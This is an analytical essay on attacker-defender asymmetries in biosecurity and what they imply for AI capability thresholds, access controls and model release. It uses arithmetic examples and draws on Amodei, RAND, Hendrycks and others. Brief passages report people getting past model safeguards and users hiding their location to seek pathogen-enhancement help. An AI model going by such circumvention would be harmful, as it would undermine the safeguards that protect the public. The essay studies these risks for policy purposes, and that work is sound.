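# Attackers, Defenders and Dual-Use AI: Why Their Requirements Differ and What That Means for Thresholds, Access and Release

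## What the asymmetry claim says

The attacker-defender asymmetry is an old idea in military and security studies that an attacker has to find only one way through, while defenders have to block every way. It matters for AI because a system that helps a medical researcher may also help someone who wants to start an outbreak, and the companies that build such systems have to decide who can use them. How strict they should be depends a good deal on whether the asymmetry is real in biology, how large it is, and which side AI helps more.

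Knowledge or a tool is *dual-use* when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a cardiologist might ask an AI system why a cancer drug weakens the heart in some patients. A good answer explains the mechanism, so the cardiologist can look for a second drug that protects against it. The same answer tells a different reader how a heart can be harmed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the general point that a system able to identify a harmful biological mechanism may also be able to identify a therapy. The dangerous part of a model is therefore hard to delete, because much of it is also the useful part. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, describe advanced AI as generally neutral between offense and defense, and say that which one it favors depends on how people develop, deploy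 and control it.

Defending against a biological attack involves preventing it, detecting it if prevention fails, and containing the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses measures for each. Prevention includes training AI models to refuse certain requests and screening orders for synthetic DNA. Detection is largely disease surveillance. Containment covers drugs, vaccines and steps such as reducing indoor transmission, which can work before the pathogen is identified. The asymmetry affects prevention most, because defenders must consider every route to an attack. A hospital treating the sick needs to know fairly little about the route the attacker took.

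### One route against all of them

The asymmetry claim is that an attacker chooses one route and one moment to attack, while a defender, who does not know the choice in advance, has to cover every route all the time.

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes the choices attackers have in computer security. They choose whom to attack, so a ransomware gang can pick the hospital with the worst defenses. They also choose when to attack and what to do once inside, while the defender has to protect against all of those possibilities at once. Attackers who fail can usually try again. But Lohn points out that within any single campaign, attackers still have to get past the full set of defenses. A failed attempt may also reveal their methods, and delay alone can defeat an attacker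 working to a deadline.

The attacker needs a *local capability edge*, meaning an advantage over defenders in one narrow task, place or moment, and does not have to be stronger overall. The defender needs something closer to *broad superiority*, meaning an advantage held continuously across most of the routes an attacker could choose. In Lohn's thought experiment, a strong defensive AI system finds and blocks one million likely methods of attack, while a much weaker offensive system comes up with only one thousand. If any one of the thousand is not among the million, the weaker side has a way in.

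Suppose there are 1,010,000 methods of attack. The defender has found and blocked a million of them, or about 99%, and the attacker has found a thousand, with both drawing at random. On average, about ten of the attacker's methods will be unblocked, and the chance that all of them are blocked is less than one in 10,000. The attacker will therefore almost certainly have an unblocked method, even though the defender found a thousand times as many.

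However, that result depends heavily on the random draw. Lohn points out that a superior system might instead find everything the inferior one finds and more, in which case an attacker with the inferior system gets nothing. Much therefore depends on how far the two sides' ideas overlap. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found that more overlap favors the defender, and they suggested that highly optimized search tools might overlap more than human experts working ad hoc. If attackers and defenders end up using similar AI models, that could help defenders, though not against an attacker with an unusual idea.

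### The coverage arithmetic

A defender who must close all the routes can easily leave one open, even when each route is very likely to be closed. Suppose there are 100 independent routes, each with a 1% chance of being open, meaning that an attempt along it would get through. The chance that all 100 are closed is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one is open is about 63%.

If *N* routes are each open with probability *p*, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. To keep that chance below 1% with 100 routes, each route can be open only about 0.01% of the time. If routes open for periods of time, 0.01% is less than one hour a year, compared with about three and a half days for 1%.

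| Chance that each route is open | 10 routes | 100 routes | 1,000 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The defender's problem is worse when the attacker can choose the moment to strike. Suppose the defender achieves the 0.01% standard on all 100 routes, and that openings come and go independently from week to week. The risk of a gap in any one week is about 1%, but the risk of at least one gap over 100 weeks is back to 63%. An attacker who can watch and wait can exploit a gap in any of those weeks.

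These figures assume that routes open independently and that the attacker finds any gap that exists, and either assumption can be wrong. If a single shared flaw opens all 100 routes together, and that flaw is present 1% of the time, the chance of at least one opening is 1% instead of 63%. The average number of open routes is the same in both cases, but shared flaws make gaps rarer and much wider when they occur. The 63% is also only the chance that a gap exists somewhere. An attacker who can try just one route, picked at random, gets through 1% of the time, and one who can try ten different routes still gets through less than 10% of the time. The difference between 1% and 63% comes mostly from the ability to search, so it matters a great deal whether AI makes searching easier for attackers, for defenders or for both. Getting through a gap is also only part of an attack, and each remaining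 step can fail, which further lowers the attacker's chance of success.

Defenders can also improve the odds by putting a second barrier behind the first, which is easier than perfecting every barrier. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives the general formula. If *n* independent layers each fail with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *N* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*^*n*)^*N*. With one layer, a 1% failure rate and 100 attempts, the chance is again 63%. If a second layer also fails 1% of the time, both fail together only 0.01% of the time, which achieves the hundredfold improvement without making either layer better. With a third such layer, the defender could face 10,000 attempts at the same 1% overall risk. Even with poor layers, about 25 defenses that each fail 43% of the time would, by Lohn's formula, hold a million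 independent attempts to less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breach.

This seems to me the most important qualification to the simple arithmetic, but it needs layers that fail for unrelated reasons.

The result also weakens if attackers learn. Lohn models an attacker who, after beating a layer once, can beat it every time. Two layers with a 1% failure rate then hold for only about 198 attempts on average. Detection still protects the defender, because if each attempt has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance of making 198 attempts unnoticed is about 0.004%. Lohn built these models for computer networks, and their probabilities should not be applied to biology.

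### Why a single ratio misleads

Security scholars use the term *offense-defense balance* for the cost of mounting an attack relative to the cost of protecting against it. A higher ratio favors the defender. In an example from the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, which Garfinkel and Dafoe quote, a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that has spent $1 million on defense, so the balance is 3:1.

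No single ratio covers all of biology or all of AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of "an" offense-defense balance, because each ratio applies to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Costs differ between a lone amateur and a state laboratory, and between an attacker who would be satisfied with a local scare and one who wants a pandemic. Corsi and colleagues add that the same AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another.

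The ratio also changes with the amount spent. Lynn-Jones's definition implies that if $3 million just beats $1 million, then $6 million just beats $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the counterexample of a border wall. A wall along half the border does little, since the attacker goes around it. Doubling the spending completes the wall and makes it far more than twice as effective.

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with a model of software flaws. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find some at random, with equal effort. The attacker can use only the flaws the defender has missed. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws. This rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. So even when both sides increase their effort equally, the attacker's advantage first grows and then shrinks. Garfinkel and Dafoe call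 the first phase *gap exploitation* and the second *defensive saturation*.

Whether biology has a saturation point is an open question. The model requires a finite set of routes and a defense that works on each one when fully deployed. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Even where saturation is possible, defenders may be unable to afford it. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that the most powerful AI may cost so much to run that cyber defenders cannot use it on everything they protect, while attackers can still afford to use it against one part.

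Cost ratios also leave out motive. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, concludes that Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities, probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran while delaying the nuclear program by less than three months. Cost alone would seem to favor defense, but the attackers still had reason to go ahead because both sides valued the program at far more than they spent. Slayton recommends discussing the balance between offense and defense only for specific operations, goals and adversaries. For biology, a list of particular asymmetries is probably more useful than any single ratio. One such list, from a 2025 RAND report summarized in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, has five asymmetries, four of which favor the attacker.

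### Uplift and the three policy tools

The asymmetry would exist without AI. Researchers try to measure what AI adds as *uplift*, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with an AI system, compared with using only the other tools available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines those other tools as openly available documents, search engines and ordinary software. In an uplift study, researchers typically give one group access to the model and compare its results with those of a group without access.

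A small uplift can still matter. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance each succeeds and the damage a success does. If a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, expected harm doubles, even though the uplift is only one percentage point. Uplift also changes over time. Once an equally capable model is freely available, a new model may add almost nothing, even if its answers would have looked dangerous two years earlier.

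AI developers have three main tools for acting on such measurements. One is a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards or to withholding release. One company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) sets its threshold at a model that gives a non-expert enough "material uplift" to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for uplift studies paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. Thresholds are hard to set because developers must use the model's ability as a proxy for what attackers and defenders will each do with it.

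*Access controls* determine who may use a capability and on what terms. They are easiest to apply to a *hosted model*, which runs on the developer's computers while users send it requests. The developer can refuse a request, keep logs, close an account or quickly tighten the filters. Under *trusted access*, the developer gives a more capable or less restricted version only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. The same approach can apply to data. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND researcher proposes tiered access to reserve the biological datasets most open to misuse for legitimate scientists. Axios notes that restricting public material may slow science.

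*Release decisions* determine whether a developer releases a model, who gets it first, and in what form. A developer can begin with a small group, as OpenAI did with approved developers for GPT-4, or open a *defender-first window*, a period in which selected defenders can use the model before its wider release. It can also publish *open weights*, the model's parameters, which anyone can then download, run and modify. This lets researchers and defenders work without asking permission, but the developer loses control of the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can remove many of the safeguards. The developer also cannot recall the copies, so it cannot undo a mistaken release, whereas it could correct a mistake about a hosted model the next day.

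## The case for restricting dangerous capabilities

How careful a developer should be about a release it cannot undo depends on how bad a mistake could be. People who favor restricting dangerous AI capabilities think a mistake involving biological capabilities could be very bad, because defenders may be unable to catch up once an attacker has started an outbreak. If they are right, most of the protection has to come from preventing attacks, and AI developers can help prevent them.

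### Five asymmetries

The list of five asymmetries, four of which favor the attacker, comes from *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, an August 2025 report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. The report is more about biology in general than about AI. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* summarizes the reasoning behind each asymmetry.

The first is speed of spread. A contagious pathogen multiplies by itself, so the attacker has nothing more to do after releasing it. Defenders still have to discover a vaccine or drug, test it, get it approved, manufacture it and distribute it. Suppose an outbreak has 100 cases when doctors notice it, and cases double every week. Ten weeks later there are about 100,000. A response that takes effect three weeks earlier faces only an eighth as many, which is why proponents worry so much about delay. This asymmetry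 depends on contagion. An agent that does not pass from person to person can still kill many people, but the number exposed does not keep growing while defenders organize.

Cost also favors the attacker. The summary puts the cost of making something dangerous at perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccine doses, stockpiles and response staff cost billions, and governments must keep paying whether or not anyone attacks. If an attack cost $500,000 and the defense cost $5 billion, the defender would spend 10,000 times as much. This ratio somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, because the same vaccine factories and hospital staff also protect against natural outbreaks, which happen regularly, and because it leaves out what attackers spend on failed attempts.

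Defenders also have to prepare for many possible threats, while an attacker can pick one, along with the time and place. Scientists know of more than 1,500 human pathogens, and countless engineered variants are possible. A vaccine against one pathogen usually does little against an unrelated one, so preparing for ten threats can cost nearly ten times as much as preparing for one. The number of pathogens matters less than it would if they were all equally dangerous, since most of the 1,500 could not cause a pandemic. It matters even less for *pathogen-agnostic* defenses, such as cleaner indoor air, which work without anyone knowing which pathogen is spreading.

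The fourth asymmetry is tolerance for failure. An attacker whose experiment fails can try again, but a single pathogen that defenders miss could cause a global catastrophe. The summary also counts foiled plots among the failures that attackers can tolerate. That seems to overstate their advantage, because attackers who are imprisoned usually can't try again, although others may learn from their mistakes.

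Only access to tools and knowledge favors defenders. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money, better laboratories and all of open science to draw on. Attackers have to work in secret, which makes it hard to hire experts, ask colleagues for advice or buy equipment without attracting attention. Access to tools and knowledge affects how many capable attackers there are, while the other four factors mostly describe what a capable attacker can do.

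Although four of the five asymmetries favor attackers, hardly anyone can exploit them if it is hard enough to become a capable attacker. That difficulty is the defenders' one advantage, but it is also the asymmetry that AI seems most likely to change. Someone with no colleague to consult can consult a model, and according to the summary, the defenders' advantage could erode as biotechnology becomes cheaper, more decentralized and AI-enabled. The main case for restriction is that AI could weaken this advantage, and developers can try to preserve it by withholding dangerous help.

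Proponents also point to COVID-19. According to RAND's *The New Bioweapons*, the death toll was relatively modest mainly because the virus was only modestly lethal, and society never really controlled it. A deadlier virus that spread just as well would have met the same defenses. This is only one pandemic, and the conclusion places little weight on the vaccines that arrived within a year. Still, the response struggled against a virus that nobody had designed to defeat it.

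### Skill and motive

The best-known version of the argument about AI comes from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei starts with a point that the technologist Bill Joy made 25 years earlier, that large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability. The danger from individuals and small groups is therefore limited as long as only a few highly trained people have the ability.

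Amodei adds that ability and motive may even be negatively correlated. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. Such a person would rarely want to kill huge numbers of people for no benefit. Amodei names several exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly 20 years. Bruce Ivins, a biodefense researcher, seems to have been behind the 2001 letter attacks in the United States. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a chemical weapon.

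Aum Shinrikyo is probably the most useful of these cases, because the cult also tried to make biological weapons and was held back by a lack of ability, not motive. Even with a member who had university training in virology, it lacked the expertise and resources to succeed.

One objection is that many terrorists are fairly well educated, which a negative correlation would not predict. Amodei replies that if an attack takes a lot of skill, the people who succeed will be skilled, whatever the correlation in the wider population. This is a good answer, but if successful attackers would look skilled either way, their records cannot show that the correlation exists. Amodei has to rely on other evidence, such as school shootings and other crimes that need little skill. He expects the kind of people who commit school shootings to attempt worse things if the skill barrier falls.

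AI could give dangerous skills to people whose temperament would have kept them from acquiring those skills themselves. A disturbed loner who lacks the discipline to become a virologist could use a model to do what a virologist can. Amodei worries less about a model revealing any particular fact than about it giving interactive help. A model could guide an average person through a process that takes weeks or months and sort out problems along the way, much as technical support does for someone who is bad with computers. Experts might also be able to do more damage than before.

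An example with invented numbers shows which parts of this argument matter most. Suppose that in a country of 200 million adults, 20,000 have the skills for a biological attack and one in a million wants to kill on that scale.

| Assumption | Expected number of people with both skill and motive |
|---|---|
| Skill and motive are unrelated | 0.02 |
| Skilled people are ten times less likely to have the motive | 0.002 |
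| AI gives everyone the skill | 200 |

Of the 100,000-fold increase from 0.002 to 200, a factor of 10,000 comes from the larger number of people with the skill, and only a factor of ten comes from the negative correlation. The argument therefore depends little on whether Amodei is right about the personalities of virologists. It depends much more on the assumption in the last row, that AI can give an ordinary person the whole skill, including the hands-on parts. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, which is far short of giving everyone a virologist's skill.

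Pathogens spread without anyone organizing them, while detection, vaccination and treatment require officials to organize large numbers of people very quickly. Amodei thinks much of the damage will be done before officials can respond, unless they are unusually fast. He supports work on early detection, air purification, protective equipment and rapid vaccines, and thinks technology could one day shift the balance toward defense. Until then, he expects preventive safeguards to be the main line of defense. He is more hopeful about computer security, where he thinks defenders could keep up with AI-assisted attacks if they invest properly.

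This also explains why Amodei worries about small actors causing destruction and large ones seizing power. To seize power, an actor has to overcome everyone else, so the strongest actors are the most dangerous. If destruction is much easier to cause than to prevent, even weak actors can cause it, and there are many more of them than strong ones.

### Would anyone try?

Amodei says the best objection, which critics rarely raise, is that very few people might use a model for an attack even if it could in principle help them. The people who would gain most from the help are unskilled and often disturbed, so their behavior is hard to predict. A biological attack could infect the attacker, does not fit the military-style fantasies that many violent people have, and is hard to aim at a particular enemy. It would also take months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience, even with a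 model guiding them.

Amodei observes in a footnote that styles of murder seem to come and go like fads, which strengthens the objection. Serial killers were common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following decades, though no new technology explains the change. Murderers apparently copy one another, and if so, a method can be available for a long time without many people using it.

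But the same observation supports Amodei's reply that attackers' lack of interest is weak protection, since a fashion that changed once for no obvious reason could change again. Some attackers have already used language models, though not for biology. The objection also overlooks ideological terrorists, who can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were. Amodei does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible. But because even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once," he worries about the total risk across millions of people over several years.

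That last phrase is true of the motive, but an attempt can still fail. In the example above, suppose only 1% of the 200 motivated people, or two, would persist through months of work. If each has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.02, or about one chance in 50. That is still alarming for an attack that could kill millions, but 0.02 expected attacks is far fewer than 200, and the estimate depends on rates of persistence and success that nobody has measured for this kind of attack.

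There is now a little evidence that some people want AI help with dangerous biological work and will take some trouble to get it. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed five attempts to get Claude's help with enhancing a pathogen or toxin, all by users who hid which country they were in. This does not show that they wanted to kill anyone. They might have worked for a state program, or been scientists trying to get around a regional block. Five detected cases also do not show how many people asked without being noticed, or how many made such requests to other companies' models. Anthropic could see these requests only because they passed through its own systems, which is a practical advantage of hosted models.

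### Keeping offensive technology from spreading

Amodei's argument is about what one company should put into its products. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a broader argument about which technologies should spread at all. It argues that dual-use technology should spread widely when it favors defense, but not when it favors offense and could cause a catastrophe. Because both conditions must hold, the rule would not restrict a technology that gives burglars a slight advantage over locksmiths, since the potential harm is limited.

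They firmly favor restricting biological capabilities, because cures take a long time to develop and many viruses still have none, while a self-replicating agent does its damage in the meantime. They also doubt that defenders can fix the problem by spending more, citing the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American program of the 1980s to intercept nuclear missiles. Despite a large investment, a reliable shield proved unfeasible, and nuclear offense stayed dominant. The comparison is only suggestive, because a partial missile shield still lets some warheads through, whereas partly reducing transmission can sometimes end an outbreak.

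The case for restriction also depends on who the attackers are. States have territory and leaders, so other states can deter them. Hendrycks and colleagues regard terrorists as less predictable, and conclude that governments have to limit what terrorists can do. They propose that governments track advanced AI chips and prevent smuggling, and that developers protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into the systems they offer to the public.

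They do not think companies can keep weights safe from the most capable states, and they say that trying would drive away much of the talent companies depend on. They want security that can stop well-funded terrorist groups and insiders who believe all models should be free. If weights could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, they consider releasing them publicly potentially far worse than having a rival superpower steal them, because a release gives the weights to the groups most likely to use them. So they propose an international agreement against releasing the weights of any model with an expert virologist's skills.

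Virologists would still need such a model for their own work, so Hendrycks and colleagues would give them trusted access and withdraw it from anyone who tried to misuse it. Their proposal is much less restrictive than a ban, because the capability would still exist and many people with a good reason to use it could do so.

The rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model because it classifies technologies, and such a model combines many of them. The same model may help defenders find software flaws and help attackers in biology. A developer that hosts the model can block the biological uses and allow the rest, but a developer that releases the weights has to make one decision about the whole model, unless it can remove the dangerous knowledge so thoroughly that users cannot restore it.

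The comparison to nuclear material is the other difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, and they credit export controls with helping to make catastrophes with nuclear weapons rare. Chips, like uranium, are physical and hard to make, but model weights are files that people can copy at almost no cost. Some biological models also need very little computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing power used for the language model GPT-3. Controls on large numbers of chips would do little to prevent someone from training a model of that size.

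### When the better model does not help

A natural response is that defenders will have AI too, and usually better AI. In Pilz and colleagues' model, as training gets more efficient, smaller developers can build what only the largest could build before, and the largest use the same improvements to build something better. The largest developers therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first and stay ahead as those capabilities spread. They could use that lead to build defenses before weaker models with the same capabilities reach malicious users.

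This works well if the defender's task resembles the attacker's. In computer security, attackers and defenders look for flaws in the same software, and finding a flaw is most of the work of fixing it, at least where people install updates promptly.

Biology is different because causing harm and repairing it are different tasks. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to develop. The attacker needs something that damages the body in one way. A cure has to undo or block the damage without harming the patient, and doctors have to get it to people in time.

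Suppose a defensive model produces a promising drug design in an hour, while a weaker model takes a month to help an attacker. The defender finishes the computer work hundreds of times faster. But if testing and manufacturing then take a year, cutting the design time from a month to an hour shortens the whole response only from 13 months to about 12, because the lead in AI applies to a small part of the defender's job.

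The lead may also shrink if models reach what Pilz and colleagues call *performance ceilings*, where further improvement no longer makes a model much more useful. Once the leaders reach a ceiling, others catch up, and the outcome depends on whether the capability favors offense or defense. Leaders could still run more copies of their models, which might help them search through drug candidates but would not speed up a clinical trial much.

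Pilz and colleagues present this as an argument about what may happen. They give no example of defenders using a stronger model to seek a cure for something made with a weaker one and failing. Better models could also help defenders in ways that do not require a cure, such as detecting an outbreak sooner. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, expect AI to improve detection and crisis response as well as to enable more sophisticated weapons. Defenders therefore should not rely on having the better model, though it may still help them.

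### From the asymmetry to a policy

Even if all of this is right and biology strongly favors the attacker, restricting AI might not work, or its benefits might not outweigh its drawbacks.

A restriction is worth having if *f* × *q* × *H* is greater than *L*, where *q* is the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack without restrictions, *H* is the harm it would do, *f* is the fraction of such attacks that the restriction prevents, and *L* is the yearly loss that the restriction causes. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, which gives an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. A restriction that prevents half of these attacks saves 500 lives a year on average. If the restriction prevents only 5% because attackers can easily use another model, it saves 50.

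The five asymmetries are mostly reasons to think *H* is large, and perhaps *q* too. They provide very little evidence about *f* or *L*. Someone could accept all five and still oppose a particular restriction, because attackers have a substitute or because the restriction holds back too much medical work.

Proponents can answer that *H* might be so large that even a small *f* is enough to justify the restriction. If an attack would kill 100 million people instead of one million, preventing 5% of attacks would save 5,000 lives a year. That is a fair point, but a large *H* also strengthens the case for every other preventive measure. The restriction then has to compete with those measures for money and political attention, though governments can pursue several at once.

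Some of those alternatives do not involve AI models. Pilz and colleagues suggest that controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders could stop an attacker even where the knowledge is widely available. Amodei supports mandatory screening as a complement to safeguards on models, and writes that the United States has no federal requirement for it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) sets out a national strategy that combines prevention with detection, attribution, response and resilience. General-purpose AI models are only one of four subjects under prevention, along with biological data, specialized biological AI tools, and the regulation of DNA synthesis and laboratories.

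There is little direct evidence on whether restrictions on models prevent attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems have resisted tens of thousands of attempts to get around their safeguards before one succeeded. Amodei accepts that people can get around the training of any model, so Anthropic adds a separate system, a *classifier*, that detects and blocks answers related to biological weapons. This evidence is about blocking answers, and how many attacks that prevents depends on what else the attacker could use and whether the answers were what the attacker lacked. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers had done significant work on evaluating the risk of AI-assisted biological threats, but that practical steps to reduce it were still underdeveloped.

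Amodei says the classifiers account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. A company that thinks they might prevent a pandemic can afford that, but a competitor could save the money by not using them. For this reason Amodei does not think voluntary action is enough, and wants governments to begin with transparency rules and add narrower requirements as the evidence of danger gets clearer.

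The larger burden of restriction probably falls on researchers. Axios reported in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs. Anthropic said at the same time that its most capable model did not make protein design and other research biology capabilities generally available. Restriction preserves the defenders' advantage in tools and knowledge if only would-be attackers lose access, but it erodes that advantage if it also shuts out a small vaccine laboratory that cannot get approval. A lot therefore depends on how quickly and fairly developers approve legitimate users.

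Perhaps the best argument for restricting dangerous capabilities first is that it gives society time to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI from spreading so that governments have time to stockpile protective equipment and make society more resilient, but they say that limiting its spread is not a permanent solution. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, similarly argues for building layered defenses before AI-enabled bioweapons become undeniably advanced or somebody shows that they work, which could happen through an attack.

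The time gained by restricting a dangerous capability is only valuable if defenders use it. If a restriction delays an attack by two years and nobody builds new defenses in that time, the attack meets the same defenses as before. But a developer can loosen an unnecessary restriction after some delay to research, whereas it cannot take back open weights. That is a good reason to start with the stricter option while the danger is uncertain, though a weaker one once attackers can get the same help from somebody else's model.

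## The case that attackers face the harder task

The case for restriction is mostly about what happens after an attack succeeds. Skeptics reply that succeeding is the hard part. An attacker needs only one successful attack, but that attack may require many things to go right in a row, and one failure can be enough to end it.

TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009) makes a version of this reply for computer security. It accepts that an intruder has to exploit only one victim to get into a company's network, but points out that the defender then has to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding. If an intruder does 20 things inside the network and each has a 5% chance of being noticed, the chance that the defender notices at least one is about 64%. Staying hidden through 20 actions is hard for the same reason that closing 100 routes is hard. This helps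 only defenders who are looking, and TaoSecurity grants that knowing where and when to look is the difficult part.

### Every step has to work

If an attack has five steps that must all succeed, and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. In general, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for biological misuse, where the chance at each step is for someone who has already completed the earlier ones.

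A product of probabilities can never be larger than the smallest of them. If one of the five steps has a 1% chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, even if the other four are certain. If the other four each have a 50% chance, the attack's chance is one in 1,600. An AI model that made those four steps certain would raise the attack's chance 16-fold, to 1%, and further help with those steps could not raise it any more.

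AI may help attackers most with steps that were never the main obstacle, which is probably the skeptics' best argument. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, which covers a 2014 book by the researcher Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, reports that in past state and terrorist programs, expertise and working conditions were much greater barriers than materials, equipment or scientific documents. If so, a model that mainly supplies what is in the documents would leave the hardest steps about as hard as before. Trials with novices could test whether models can also pass on practical skill.

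The 1% cap may not hold, because a step may have more than one route through it. If the routes are independent and the attacker can try them all, the step fails only when every route fails. Two routes with a 50% chance each give the step a 75% chance, and three give it about 88%. If all five steps had two such routes, the attack would succeed about 24% of the time instead of 3%. A step with ten routes, each with a 1% chance, has an almost 10% chance of success. Anterola and colleagues think some stages of a biological attack have substitutes, so that simply multiplying the steps' probabilities understates the risk, but they call this a contested expert judgment. An attacker with time for only one route gets no benefit from the others.

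Differences in skill cause a different problem. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, points out that a surgeon who has succeeded at ten operations is probably better than average, and so more likely than the average surgeon to succeed at the eleventh. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance at every step and the other half have a 10% chance. The average at each step is 50%, as before. But 59% of the capable half complete all five steps, so about 30% of all attackers succeed, roughly ten times the 3% found by multiplying the averages. Using conditional chances, as Anterola and colleagues do, avoids the error. But this requires estimating how people who have completed three steps would do at the fourth, which almost nobody has observed.

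There may also be no single hardest step. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed said that no single technical barrier would block every attempt, and that removing one would not guarantee success. They compared the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. If two of the five steps each have a 10% chance of success and the other three each have a 50% chance, the overall chance is about one in 800. If AI raises one of the hard steps to 50%, success becomes five times as likely, and if it raises both, 25 times as likely. A developer who tests for one barrier at a time could therefore miss most of the danger from a model that lowers several. Anterola and colleagues think the physical and hands-on barriers still hold but that AI design tools and laboratory automation are eroding them. They describe the reassurance from a hard step as a "monitored, time-limited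 assumption".

The debate about nuclear terrorism shows why such calculations should be treated with caution. *The Atomic Terrorist* (Mueller, 2008) argued that terrorists would have to get past so many independent barriers that a nuclear attack was extremely unlikely. According to *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017), Mueller's estimate was about one in three billion per year, while the political scientist Graham Allison put the chance above one in two. Matthew Bunn, who also multiplied steps, got 29% over a decade. The highest and lowest estimates differ by nine orders of magnitude. Multiplying many steps can easily produce such gaps, because 20 steps with a one-in-three chance each give about one in 3.5 billion, while 20 steps with a 90% chance each give 12%.

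Downes and Hobbs also object that engineers developed these models for systems such as nuclear reactors, whose parts fail at fairly steady rates, whereas terrorists change their plans. When airports installed metal detectors, terrorist groups carried out fewer hijackings but more hostage-takings and assassinations, which killed about as many people. A fixed probability for each step can therefore mislead, so Downes and Hobbs would use the models to find out where experts disagree, not to forecast attacks. In biology, adaptation could raise or lower the risk. An attacker who meets a hard step may find a way around it, or may give up on biology and build a bomb, which is still terrible but cannot cause a pandemic.

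### How many people try

A 3.125% chance of success per attempt is not very reassuring if there are many attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is about 27% in ten attempts and 96% in a hundred. Having to complete every step makes any single attempt likely to fail, but an attacker who can keep trying may still succeed.

| Chance at each of five steps | Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
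|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8% | 56% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 27% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 0.24% | 2.4% | 22% | 91% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.1% | 27% |

Making every step of an attack moderately harder greatly reduces the chance that the whole attempt succeeds. If an attack has five independent steps, cutting the chance of success at each from 50% to 20% makes an attempt about a hundred times less likely to succeed, so attackers would need about a hundred times as many attempts for the same overall chance. Raising the chance at each step from 50% to 60% instead makes an attempt about two and a half times as likely to succeed. When the chance per attempt is small, doubling the number of attempts raises the overall risk about as much as doubling that chance. The number of people who try therefore matters as much as the difficulty, which is why both appear in the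 usual formula for expected harm.

The table assumes that attempts are independent, which is more plausible for a hundred different attackers than for one attacker who tries a hundred times. Someone who misunderstands a step may fail at it every time. Most attackers also give up. Righetti estimates, using evidence from terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, that about 32% of attackers who put in at least a month of effort would continue for three months and 8% for a year. Aum Shinrikyo turned to a chemical weapon after several failures with biological ones.

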